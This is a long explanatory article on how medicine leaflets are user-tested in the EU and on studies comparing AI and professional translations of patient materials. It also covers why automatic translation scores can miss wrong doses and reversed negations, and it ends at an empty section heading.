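EU law also requires companies to consult the kind of patients who will use a leaflet, to make sure it is "legible, clear and easy to use". The law does not prescribe a method, but the European Commission described one in its 2009 readability guideline (copy on the website of Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM, 2025).

The company first decides which information matters most for using the medicine safely, then writes 12 to 15 questions about it and a list of correct answers. An interviewer gives each reader a full-color copy of the leaflet and asks the questions aloud, in a different order and different words from the text, so that readers can't succeed just by spotting a matching phrase. They have to find the information, explain it in their own words and say what they would do.

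Doctors, nurses and pharmacists are not allowed to take part in reader tests. The Commission suggests including people who find written information difficult, because a leaflet they can use will be easier for everyone. Including them would correct a weakness of many questionnaire projects, whose interviewees were mostly well educated.

After a small pilot, the company tests and revises the leaflet until ten readers give satisfactory results. Ten new readers then try the same version. For each question, 90 percent of the readers must find the information, and 90 percent of those must understand it. Since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the Commission's guideline requires at least 16 of the 20 readers to answer each question correctly.

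Here are invented results for a leaflet with 12 questions:

| Question | Readers who found the passage | Readers who also answered correctly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should you take each day? | 20 | 19 | Pass |
| What should you do if you miss a dose? | 19 | 15 | Fail |
| Which painkiller should you avoid? | 18 | 16 | Pass |
| Each of the other nine questions | 20 | 20 | Pass |

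The readers gave 230 correct answers out of 240, or 96 percent, but the leaflet fails because companies are not allowed to average the results across questions. Most readers found the advice on missed doses, so moving it or printing it in bold would not help much. The company has to rewrite the advice and test it on new readers.

The pass mark is still fairly lenient. If 10 percent of patients would misunderstand the dose, the leaflet would pass on that question about 96 percent of the time. If 30 percent would misunderstand it, the leaflet would pass about one time in four. The test also covers only what the company asks about, so it may miss a confusing sentence about a rare side effect.

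### What a test in one language leaves unchecked

The Commission considers it normally enough to test one language version. It expects the others to be "faithful" translations, which keep the same core meaning but allow for regional differences. It warns that very literal translation can produce unnatural phrases that patients find hard to understand. The company must review the translations thoroughly but does not have to show them to readers.

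An improvement made after testing can therefore disappear in translation. Suppose that readers of the English leaflet don't know the word "hypertension", so the company changes it to "high blood pressure". A German translator might then write *Hypertonie*, the medical term, instead of the everyday word *Bluthochdruck*. The translation is accurate, and a reviewer at a medicines agency, who reads such words every day, might not notice the problem. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, the Commission recommended that translations keep the lay language gained through user testing.

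User testing would also be very good at catching certain translation errors. If "2 tablets" became "3 tablets" in the Portuguese leaflet, all 20 Portuguese readers would find the sentence, understand it and answer "three", so the first interview would be enough to reveal the error. But the list of correct answers must come from the approved English text. If it came from the Portuguese leaflet, "three" would be marked correct and all 20 readers would pass.

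Testing every translation in full would take 500 interviews, 20 in each of 25 languages, which probably explains why the Commission doesn't ask for it. Testing with five readers in each language would take 125 interviews and could still find the worst errors, since five readers are usually enough to expose a mistake that misleads half of all patients.

### Scoring an action and discussing a meaning

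User testing resembles the cognitive debriefing of questionnaires. The main differences are these:

| | User test of a leaflet | Debriefing on a questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 20 for the final version | 5 to 8 in the ISPOR steps |
| Task | Find the information, explain it and say what to do | Say what each item means |
| Standard for judging the answer | A list of correct answers | The concept definition, if the interviewer uses it |
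| Pass mark | 16 of 20 on each question | Often none |
| Languages tested | Normally one | Normally every new translation |

The European system tests only one version of a leaflet on readers. Questionnaire projects test every translation, but their test is less strict.

People often think they have understood a label when they haven't, so it helps to check whether they can act on it correctly. *Developing and user testing new pharmacy label formats* (Tong, 2021) describes a test in which 40 people each tried three labels for fictitious medicines. After revisions, another 20 people each tried four. The labels gave the dosing in different ways, such as the number of doses a day, explicit times, or the interval between doses. People had to find and understand the information, then use it to plan a dosing schedule. For example, someone who reads "every 12 hours" and plans to take the medicine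 at 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. has made a mistake, even if they say the label is clear.

Most questionnaire items have no correct answer, but an interviewer could create one by describing an imaginary patient. For the worst-pain item, this patient's pain might be 3 for most of the day and 8 for an hour. If readers chose 3 or 4 for the patient, that would show that the Spanish translation had lost "worst", which an ordinary interview could easily miss. This method could work for time frames, frequencies and words like "worst", but it would work less well for an item such as "I have felt downhearted", which has no equally obvious right answer.

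### "Once" on Spanish labels in the Bronx

Unlike a leaflet, which is the same for every patient, a pharmacy label gives directions for one patient. The pharmacist prints it while the customer waits, so a regulator cannot review each translation first. In the 2000s, many New York pharmacies relied on software to print Spanish labels, and the pediatrician Iman Sharif studied how well this worked.

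An early survey covered all 161 pharmacies in the Bronx, where many people speak Spanish. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, reports that 31 percent could not provide Spanish labels. It also reports that one chain's program couldn't translate "dropperful" or "for thirty days". According to American Medical News (2006), 86 percent of the pharmacies that did provide Spanish labels used a computer program, and only one had a Spanish-speaking pharmacist to check the result.

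Sharif and Julia Tse then examined the labels themselves in a larger study, published in *Pediatrics* in 2010. According to Zhang (2015), in *Accuracy of Computer-Generated, Spanish-Language Medicine Labels*, the study covered 286 pharmacies, and again 86 percent of those with Spanish labels used software. Another 11 percent asked staff to translate, and 3 percent used a professional interpreter. Sharif and Tse examined 76 labels from 13 programs and found errors in half of them. The most common error was mixing Spanish and English, which occurred in 43 percent of the labels, according to Pharmacy Times.

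The best-known example is the word "once", which some programs left in English. In Spanish, *once* means "eleven", so a patient who should take a tablet once a day could read the label as eleven a day. ABC7 Chicago's *Computer-translated Rx labels often have errors* (2010) describes a man who was supposed to take two blood pressure medicines once a day and took 11 pills. Other labels had "by the little" for "by mouth", probably because a one-letter mistake turned *boca* (mouth) into *poca* (little).

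Nearly all the pharmacies said that a pharmacist checked the labels, but most of them were not fluent in Spanish, according to Reuters' *Drug label accuracy lost in translation* (2010). Someone who reads only English would probably not question the word "once" on a Spanish label, though it means "eleven" in Spanish. A Spanish speaker without the original prescription could see that the sentence was odd, but might not guess what it should say. Comparing the two texts would expose the error, and so would asking a Spanish-speaking customer how many tablets they planned to take.

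The error rate of 50 percent is less precise than a sample of 76 labels suggests, because the labels came from only 13 programs. A program that leaves "once" in English will probably do so on every label with that word, so the 76 labels contain much less information than 76 independent translations would. The rate also depends on which directions were on the labels. Sharif and Tse counted faulty labels, not patients who took the wrong dose, so the rate does not show that half of the customers were in danger.

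Contemporary Pediatrics dates the survey to September 2007, long before large language models, so its error rate can't be used to estimate today's. A current model is unlikely to leave half a sentence in English, and its mistakes are more likely to be in fluent Spanish, where a quick look won't reveal them. A new audit would have to collect labels from the programs pharmacies use now, count the faulty words, and ask Spanish-speaking patients what they would do after reading the labels.

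### Rules in New York and California

The Translation People's *US survey highlights the perils of machine translation for medicine labelling* mentions a law that took effect in 2009 and required New York pharmacies to provide multilingual labels. The company, which sells translations, presents the Bronx survey as a response to this law. But the survey took place two years before the law took effect, so it can't show whether the law improved anything.

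The 2009 law applied to pharmacy chains in New York City. New York State passed its own law in 2012. Under the state's rules, chains with at least eight pharmacies in the state must offer free label translation and interpreting in the most common foreign languages. The pharmacies still have to find a good translation for each direction on the label.

California's Board of Pharmacy has published translations of standard directions, such as "Take 1 pill at bedtime", in Chinese, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. A 2015 state law requires pharmacies to provide translated directions on request, but only for the directions and languages the board has covered. The patient also gets the directions in English.

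With a fixed list of standard directions, translators can check each sentence thoroughly once, and pharmacies can reuse it on thousands of labels. A program then can't mistranslate "Once a day", because it needs no new translation. EMA's templates similarly contain standard wording in every language. But a list can't cover every prescription. Directions for lowering a steroid dose over three weeks, for example, don't fit a standard sentence, and such directions are also the easiest to misunderstand.

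Drug companies can also make the original text safer to translate. In its readability guideline, the Commission advises writing "250 mg" rather than "0.25 g" and "2.5 mg" rather than "2.50 mg", and spelling out "micrograms". It rules out negative statements about how a medicine enters the body, such as "Not for intravenous use". If a label names the correct route instead, no one can reverse its meaning by dropping "not". Using fewer decimals also leaves fewer chances to confuse the English decimal point with the comma that many European languages use.

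### Machine translation at the regulators

Under a policy that EMA (2026) adopted in June, visitors to its website can now machine-translate most pages in their browser with a tool from the European Commission. The tool does not translate documents, including medicine leaflets. Companies still prepare the leaflet translations, and EMA reviews them with the help of national experts.

EMA's *Languages on this website* tells visitors that the site's translation tool gives a "basic understanding" of a page, and that quality may vary with the text, the language and the time of translation. Nobody reviews the translation before the visitor reads it. It is available only during that visitor's session, so an auditor has to save the pages as they appear. Visitors can rate a translation by answering two questions, but those who can't read the English original can judge only whether the text seems clear.

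This division makes sense, because a mistake on a page about EMA's committees matters less than a mistake in a dose. But leaflets could still involve machine translation. EMA asks companies to use a reputable provider that specializes in medical terminology, and such a provider could have a machine write the first draft and a person correct it. The national reviewer would then have the same two weeks to find errors in a more fluent text.

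More people may soon depend on these translations. The EU's new medicines law enters into force on December 23, 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Eunews (2026) reported in March that, under the agreement, packages will carry a QR code that links to the leaflet in all EU languages. A Romanian patient in Spain could then read the Romanian leaflet on a phone instead of the Spanish one in the box. This should prevent some mistakes, but the patient may be relying on a text that no Romanian reader has tested.

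Marshall (2026) reports in *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information* that Britain's regulator, the MHRA, also wants all product information, including leaflets, to be available digitally by 2030. The AI in the same strategy is for spotting possible safety problems with medicines earlier. In a separate project, *Improving Patient Information* (2026), the MHRA plans to make leaflets clearer and more accessible. It will carry out the action plan with partners in 2026 and 2027.

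Digital leaflets make it easy to offer an AI translation or a simplified version. The European reader test could show whether patients understand these versions. Researchers would take a leaflet that has passed in English, have a model translate it, and give 20 readers either that text or the company's approved translation. Both groups would answer the same questions, scored against the English answers. The test could also be used for hospital discharge instructions, for which researchers have already compared AI and professional translations. For a simplified leaflet, the questions would need to cover the warnings in the full text, because leaving out the difficult parts can make a leaflet very easy to read.

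## AI translations compared with professional ones

Researchers often use automatic scores to compare AI and professional translations, because a program can score thousands of sentences in minutes without anyone who reads the target language. Fewer studies have asked bilingual experts or patients to judge the translations. Automatic scores and human judgments sometimes differ, partly because a translation with a dangerous mistake can still score high.

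### How the automatic scores work

BLEU measures how much of a machine translation's wording also appears in a reference translation, usually one by a professional. A program calculates the share of the machine translation's single words that are also in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, lowered if the translation is shorter than the reference. It runs from 0 to 1, and identical texts score 1.

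Suppose the reference is "Take 2 tablets every morning with a full glass of water and call your doctor if you feel dizzy", and the machine's version has "3 tablets" but is otherwise the same. Then 18 of the 19 words match, along with 16 of 18 pairs, 15 of 17 runs of three and 14 of 16 runs of four:

BLEU = (18/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16)^¼ ≈ 0.90

A harmless rewording, "Each morning take 2 tablets with a full glass of water and phone your doctor if you feel dizzy", scores only 0.64, much lower than the translation with the wrong dose.

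METEOR matches single words and then deducts a little if they come in a different order. In English, it also counts other forms of a word and synonyms, such as "phone" for "call", as matches, so rewording lowers the score less. But it gives the version with the wrong dose a score of about 0.95.

COMET is meant to compare meanings instead of words. A language network turns the source sentence, the translation and usually a reference translation into long lists of numbers. A second component uses these lists to predict how a person would score the translation, having been trained on scores people gave to earlier ones. COMET agrees with human judges better than BLEU does, but Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that it doesn't penalize wrong numbers enough, which matters when a text contains doses.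 They had a program produce 100 translations of each sentence and picked the one that COMET scored as most similar to the rest. For a German sentence about a musician who left a band in 1970, the chosen translation gave the year as 1980. When they used the worse of two COMET versions, about 17 percent of the numbers in the chosen translations were wrong, compared with under 5 percent when they used BLEU.

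When two translations differ only in a number, COMET usually gives the correct one the higher score. But it can favor the one with the wrong number when the other has some different flaw, as real translations often do. Amrhein and Sennrich tested COMET versions from 2020 and 2021, so later ones may be better. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that scores from different papers may not be comparable, because software versions and settings affect them.

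LaBSE needs no reference translation. It turns any text into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists *u* and *v*:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

Texts with similar meanings should have lists of numbers that point in nearly the same direction, which gives a similarity score close to 1. One wrong figure in a long text may hardly change that direction because the rest of the text is the same. *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020), which introduced LaBSE, suggests that training the model on pairs of translations may have made it good at recognizing equivalent sentences but not at distinguishing finer degrees of similarity.

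Even reversing the meaning may have little effect on such a score. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "No evidence of tumour" with "Evidence of tumour" using three other, similar models and found similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. All three models rated "RCC" and "Renal cell carcinoma" as less similar than that pair, although the first is an abbreviation of the second.

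### Questionnaires scored against their official translations

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can machine translation match human expertise?*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google Translate on parts of two questionnaires for patients having breast or facial surgery. The models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers used only official translations published since January 2022, because older ones might have been in the models' training data.

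GPT-4's average METEOR score against the official versions was 0.91 in Dutch but 0.31 in Arabic. Most of that gap may come from how the score is calculated. Outside English, the software counted only exact matches, so an Arabic synonym or a different form of the same word scored nothing.

The researchers therefore relied more on round trips, in which the machines translated each version back into English. GPT-4's translations scored 0.81 and Google Translate's 0.80, slightly higher than the 0.76 for the official human translations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the human translators may have lost points by adapting items to the local culture, which is part of their job.

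They also found that translations with a high average score can still contain changes in meaning. GPT-4's translations into Dutch and back averaged 0.93, the highest in the study, yet "I feel okay about myself" came back as "I feel good about myself". Someone who feels just okay would agree with the first sentence but perhaps not the second. Nobody on the team was an expert in Dutch, so they couldn't tell whether the meaning had changed in the translation into Dutch or in the translation back.

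Vashisht (2026) tested newer systems on a better-known questionnaire in *Benchmarking AI-Powered Translation of the EQ-5D-5L*. The EQ-5D-5L asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, with five levels of severity for each. In August 2025, GPT-4.1, Google Translate, Amazon Translate and DeepL translated its 43 pieces of text into Danish, Dutch, French, German and Spanish. Vashisht compared the results with the official translations using BLEU, METEOR and two measures that predict human judgments, COMET and BLEURT.

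The median COMET scores were between 0.85 and 0.95, which Vashisht treats as strong similarity. In French, the median BLEU scores were only 0.10 to 0.22 although COMET was about 0.91, so the machine translations probably had much the same meaning as the official text but used different words. Translations of simple sentences often matched the official text exactly. For instance, all four services produced the official German for "I have severe pain or discomfort".

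The worst results were mostly in the short headings above the questions:

| English heading | Official translation | Machine translation | Problem | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | *Autonomie de la personne* (French) | *Soins auto-administrés* (Google) | Suggests medical treatment that patients give themselves | 0.40 |
| Mobility | *Bevægelighed* (Danish) | *Mobilitet* (GPT-4.1) | Suggests transport or social mobility | 0.34 |
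| Anxiety or depression | *Angst / somberheid* (Dutch) | *Angst / depressie* (DeepL) | Names an illness where the official text has gloom | 0.42 |

These headings may do little harm, because the text below them often makes the meaning clear. For example, the French for "I have no problems washing or dressing" was often correct. The machines also translated each piece of text separately, so they translated "Mobility" without the question about walking that would have clarified its meaning. A fairer test would give them the whole questionnaire and the concept definitions.

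Vashisht reports that the four services had similar numbers of problem passages, from 85 to 92 each. This is weaker evidence of similar quality than it seems, because the method flagged the lowest 5 percent of scores for each service, language and measure. With 43 pieces of text, that is about three each time, however good the translation is. The low COMET scores for the headings would not help a team with a new questionnaire, which has no official translation for comparison. The EQ-5D-5L's translations are also widely used, so the systems may have learned some of their wording in training.

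### Round trips with models from late 2025

The newest of these comparisons, by Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, covered GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The models translated 22 documents for patients, about vaccines and cancer, into eight languages: Arabic, Chinese, Haitian Creole, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Each model then translated its own text back into English, in a separate session so that it could not see the original. It also back-translated the professional versions of the same documents. The figures are average LaBSE similarities to the original English:

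| Model | Round trip of its own translation | Its back-translation of the professional version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.987 | 0.942 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.957 | 0.940 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.921 | 0.928 |

Three of the four models scored higher than the professionals. They may have translated more accurately, but round-trip scores also favor literal wording, such as the Brazilian Portuguese "o meu pensamento é claro", and penalize a professional who replaces an American phrase with one that Vietnamese patients know.

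Anyaegbuna and colleagues repeated the back-translations with different models to check whether each model had been undoing its own mistakes when it translated back. The average score fell by only 0.0009. Claude Opus 4.5's translations had the largest drop, from 0.987 to 0.976, but still scored well above the professional ones. So the quirks of individual models explain little of the result. But changing the back-translator can't expose mistakes that the models share, or words like *depressiv* whose back-translations look right.

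The models' translations also closely resembled one another, with an average similarity of 0.946. Anyaegbuna and colleagues argue that if one model were systematically wrong, its translations would diverge from the rest. This is true if the error is specific to that model and large enough to affect the score.

The documents are also public, so a model may have learned the English text in training and reproduced it from memory. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the sentences of ten documents before translation. The scores did not change significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and language, so memory probably wasn't the main reason for the high scores, but Claude Opus 4.5's score in Tagalog fell by 6 percent.

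In the same test, the LaBSE similarity between the English originals and their shuffled versions was only 0.81, even though nothing had been translated and both contained the same doses and warnings. A document with every sentence intact can therefore score far below a translation with a mistake in it.

Long documents raise a further problem because LaBSE accepts at most 512 tokens, according to *Are the Best Multilingual Document Embeddings simply Based on Sentence Embeddings?* (2023). Software may ignore any text beyond that limit. To deal with this, *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) also split long texts into blocks of 250 words and averaged the results. Anyaegbuna and colleagues don't mention splitting theirs. If they didn't, and their software ignored the extra text, an error near the end of a long leaflet could not have affected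 its score.

Averaging across documents hides rare errors even when the measure detects them. Each model produced about 176 translations. If one of them told patients to take a medicine they should avoid, and this lowered its similarity by 0.01, the model's average would fall by 0.01 / 176, or about 0.00006. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5's translations and the professional ones was 0.045, several hundred times as large. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss invented doses or an omitted "do not", and they conclude that their data cannot support relaxing human review of critical documents.

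### Patients and experts judge questionnaires

The most careful comparison with patients comes from Denmark. In *Comparing ChatGPT-4 and Human Translation of an Outcome Questionnaire*, Sørensen, Gram-Hanssen and colleagues (2025) produced two translations of a questionnaire for people who have had hernia surgery. Four human translators made one by forward and back-translation with a committee review. GPT-4 Turbo made the other in December 2023 or January 2024. Twenty patients rated both versions without knowing which was which. The researchers then revised each version after interviewing ten patients about it, and 18 of the 20 patients rated the revised versions.

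Before the interviews, the human version had a median rating of 5 out of 5 for readability, comprehension, language and overall impression, while GPT-4's had 4. Eighteen of the 20 patients preferred the human version. After the interviews, none of the ratings differed significantly between the two versions. Nine patients still preferred the human version, two preferred GPT-4's and seven had no preference.

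Sørensen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 may be a suitable substitute for forward and back-translation if people check the result and test it on patients. The study gives reasonable support for requiring that checking and testing. But with only 18 patients, a real difference between the translations could easily have gone unnoticed, and nine preferences against two suggest there may have been one. The patients also read only the Danish text, so their ratings are not evidence of accuracy.

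Getting a usable translation from GPT-4 also took more work than the comparison suggests. Early prompts led to omissions, additions and changes of meaning, so the researchers rewrote the prompt until the output was complete. A hernia specialist then helped correct outdated terms and small grammatical errors. The final prompt allowed the model to "interpret content to improve clarity", which most questionnaire developers would not let a translator do.

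A Dutch project had a design better suited to finding errors of meaning. *Pilot study using artificial intelligence in the translation of PROMIS sexual function*, by Teela, van Gastel and colleagues, compared translations of 58 items about sexual function and satisfaction produced by the usual human procedure, ChatGPT-3.5 and DeepL. Fourteen experts in questionnaires, sexuality or language saw the English alongside the translations, in random order and without knowing how each was produced. They rated individual translations, chose the best of the three for each item, and chose the best complete set. The published abstract doesn't include the results, which were left for a conference talk, so the project can't yet count as evidence for either side. The human version had also been through five reviews and a test with 20 adults, so the experts were comparing a finished text with two unrevised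 drafts.

In *Using AI in Forward-Backward Translation of Questionnaires*, Andersen, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2026) used GPT-3.5 and Microsoft Bing Copilot to translate 26 items for men invited to prostate cancer screening, with only the prompt "translate to Polish". Two native speakers found that 18 of GPT-3.5's items needed no changes, 6 had minor wording problems and 2 had major problems. For Copilot, the counts were 19, 4 and 3.

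In most of the major problems, the software had added or dropped a word such as "not". Most of these errors were in a test of knowledge about prostate cancer, where reversing a statement also reverses the correct answer, so a man who knew the facts would have lost a point. The reviewers corrected all these errors before the back-translation. The paper's abstract leaves them out and mentions only minor differences in wording.

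These rates are very rough because there were so few items. Two errors in 26 items is 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 25 percent. GPT-3.5 was also several generations old when the paper appeared in February 2026. The study shows that fluent machine translations have contained reversed statements, but it does not show how often current models produce them.

### Discharge instructions and the gap between languages

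Hospitals give patients written instructions when they go home, and mistakes in these can do direct harm. Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation*, compared professional translations of 20 standard instructions with versions by GPT-4 and Google Translate. The machines did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, raters found potentially clinically significant errors in 33 percent of cases for GPT-4, 23 percent for Google Translate and 8 percent for the professionals. (These are probably shares of ratings rather than of documents, since 8.3 percent of 20 documents is not a whole number.)

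Standard discharge instructions are clearer than those doctors write in a hurry. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) used 34 instructions that a children's hospital in Seattle had actually issued, divided into 148 sections. The AI translations came from Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system, not a large language model. Professional translators scored each section without knowing who or what had translated it. They counted an error as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

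| Language | AI sections with a clinically impactful error | Professional sections with such an error |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

In an instruction for parents to check the tube's position before each feeding, one translation used "test tube" for a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach. Another left out the instruction to take rescue medication. In a warning about changes in sensation after surgery, a third had "changes in poetry", which would puzzle a reader but probably not mislead one.

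Twenty of the 34 professionally translated Chinese instructions contained at least one clinically impactful error by this standard. Either professional translation is riskier than hospitals assume or the raters were strict. Each rater scored about half the sections in a language, so one strict rater could have had a large effect. The absolute percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between AI and professional translations is more reliable because the same person always scored both versions of a section.

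Results for a large language model were more mixed. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, had 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rate translations by the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. In Armenian, its translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.6 for professional ones. It also did badly in Somali, but in Bengali it scored 3.6 and the professionals 3.5.

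The same study tested post-editing, in which a professional corrects a machine's draft. The corrected Armenian averaged 3.9, higher than the version professionals had translated from scratch. Across the six languages, post-editing took an average of 7 minutes per text instead of 17, although in Armenian it saved hardly any time, presumably because there was so much to correct. The main exception on quality was Somali, where the corrected drafts were still rated lower than the professional versions for accuracy and fluency.

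The raters in that study agreed only moderately with one another in five of the six languages. This difficulty is common and persists with newer technology. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared how people and language models marked errors in translations. On some tasks, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but that agreement was often low and varied with the language and subject.

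The usual explanation for the gap between languages is the amount of text available for training. Anyaegbuna and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1 percent of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Spanish makes up 4.4 percent and Haitian Creole 0.003 percent. The number of speakers doesn't reliably indicate how much text is available, since Bengali has far more speakers than most European languages but much less text online.

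But training data can't be the whole explanation. Chinese makes up 6.2 percent of Common Crawl, more than Spanish, yet Azure's Chinese translations had errors in half the sections, and GPT-4o's were generally worse than the professionals'. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues had better results with GPT-4 on emergency department instructions. At least 90 percent of sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese, but fewer were accurate in Russian, which has more web text than either. Results for one language are therefore a poor guide to results for another, even when both are common online. Spanish has been the safest choice throughout. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations clinically acceptable and flagged only one, for regional vocabulary.

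The gap may have narrowed since GPT-4. In the study by Anyaegbuna and colleagues, the average round-trip score was 0.955 for Haitian Creole and 0.954 for Spanish. But the COMET scores, which compare the translations with professional ones, were 0.837 for the two low-resource languages, Haitian Creole and Tagalog, and 0.879 for the high-resource ones. The models may still be worse at the low-resource languages, or COMET may be less reliable for them. A high round-trip score is also not very reassuring in Tagalog, because the models didn't translate 68 percent of the English medical terms the researchers checked for, and an untranslated word comes back unchanged whether or not patients understand it. The researchers found no significant link between untranslated terms and scores in the low-resource languages, which makes these terms a less likely explanation for the high scores but doesn't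 show that patients know them.

The 33 percent error rate describes GPT-4 in 2024 and shouldn't be used to estimate the risk today, but the high round-trip scores don't show that the risk is gone. Bilingual raters could settle the question by scoring a current model's Haitian Creole translations on the severity scale that earlier studies used.

### What machine drafts do to survey answers

*The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties* reports a German experiment on whether machine translation changes the answers people give. In it, 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists translated an English questionnaire into German, some from scratch and others by correcting a machine's draft. About 250 people then answered each of the 32 versions online, and the researchers compared the average answers with those from the official translation.

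The averages varied between versions, sometimes substantially. Earlier experiments had found that wording hardly affected average scores, but the versions they tested had mostly been produced by teams or in several steps. Here, a single translator produced each version. Versions based on a machine draft varied less and were closer to the official translation. Social scientists who translated from scratch were more likely than professionals to produce versions with extreme results.

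A disadvantage of machine drafts was that uncorrected errors shifted answers in the same direction across versions, whether the translators were professionals or social scientists. Suppose a mistranslation raises the average answer by half a point. If one of 16 independent translators makes that mistake, the average across their versions rises by about 0.03 points. If the mistake is in a machine draft that all 16 use and nobody corrects it, the average rises by 0.5 points. Comparing two forward translations based on that draft would not reveal the mistake, because both would contain it.

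The official translation was only a benchmark, so being closer to it does not prove that a version better measures what the original English measures. Still, this experiment is more relevant to clinical trials than the others because it compares answers instead of ratings or similarity scores.

### The age of the models

The table lists the main comparisons. Many of the papers appeared a year or more after the researchers ran the models, and several don't give the exact dates of the runs.

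| Study | System and date | Languages | Judges | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google Translate; 2023 | Arabic, Dutch, Hungarian, Italian, Malay, Vietnamese | METEOR | Round trips 0.78 to 0.81; human versions 0.76 |
| Sørensen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo; December 2023 to January 2024 | Danish | 20 patients | Human version preferred 18 to 2 before interviews, 9 to 2 after |
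| Brewster and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4, Google Translate; published July 2024 | Haitian Creole, Portuguese, Spanish | Human raters | More serious errors than professionals in Haitian Creole only |
| Brewster and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o; November 2024 version | Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, Chinese, Somali, Spanish | 42 linguists, clinicians and caregivers | Worst in Armenian and Somali; similar to professionals in Bengali and Spanish |
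| Martos and colleagues | Azure AI Translator; published September 2025 | Chinese, Somali, Spanish, Vietnamese | Professional translators | Clinically impactful errors in 7% (Spanish) to 92% (Somali) of sections |
| Vashisht | GPT-4.1, Google Translate, Amazon Translate, DeepL; August 2025 | Danish, Dutch, French, German, Spanish | Four automatic scores | Median COMET 0.85 to 0.95; weakest in headings |
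| Anyaegbuna and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2; late 2025 | Eight, including Haitian Creole and Tagalog | Automatic scores | Round trips 0.92 to 0.99; professional versions 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Andersen and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Bing Copilot; published February 2026 | Polish | Two native speakers | Major problems in 2 and 3 of 26 items |
| Teela and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5, DeepL; undated | Dutch | 14 experts | No results in the abstract |
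| *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties* | Machine drafts corrected by people; undated | German | About 8,000 survey responses | Less variation, but a shared bias when errors remained |

People judged translations from the older systems, but the models from late 2025 had only automatic scores. The newest results look best partly because nobody has examined those translations as closely.

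*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent models. More than 300 contributors wrote 3,456 examples in 109 languages that leading systems struggle to translate. Because the contributors looked for failures, the examples show what kinds of mistakes remain, but not how often models make them on ordinary text.

One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google Translate all used the Czech word *sestry*, which means female nurses, although the nurses must be men to hold that record. A fluency review would probably miss the mistake because the Czech sentences are fluent. A back-translation review would probably miss it too, because *sestry* would likely be translated back as "nurses", which has no gender in English.

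Each example comes with a written rule against the likely error, in this case that the word for "nurse" must not imply a woman. Another model checks the translation against the rule. Zouhar and colleagues point out that a model asked only for a general quality score may miss an error for the same reason that the translating model made it, and that checking for a specific error is much easier. For a questionnaire, the concept definitions could provide similar rules, such as that the pain item must refer to the worst pain, not the average.

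## Tests of ways to catch machine translation errors

People who can't read the original language have little except fluency to judge a translation by. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how this affects trust. They showed 89 people in the US five machine translations of foreign news, all supposedly from the same system. After rating their trust, participants saw a human translation of the same passage and could change their rating. Everyone saw the same good translations except for the fourth, which was good for 29 people, clumsy for 32, and fluent but wrong in meaning for 28. A comprehension question confirmed that these 28 had taken in the wrong meaning.

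After the clumsy translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, though it recovered with the next good translation. After the fluent but wrong translation, trust fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the group that had seen no errors. Participants' rating of the wrong translation didn't fall when they saw the human version (3.00 before, 3.11 after).

This was a pilot study with one example of each type of mistake. Nobody checked whether participants noticed that the human translation contradicted the machine's, and they faced no consequences for trusting it. With fewer than 30 people in a group, the study would also often have missed a fall of less than a point. Still, the result is worrying for newer systems, whose translations are rarely clumsy.

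### Physicians who could not read the translation

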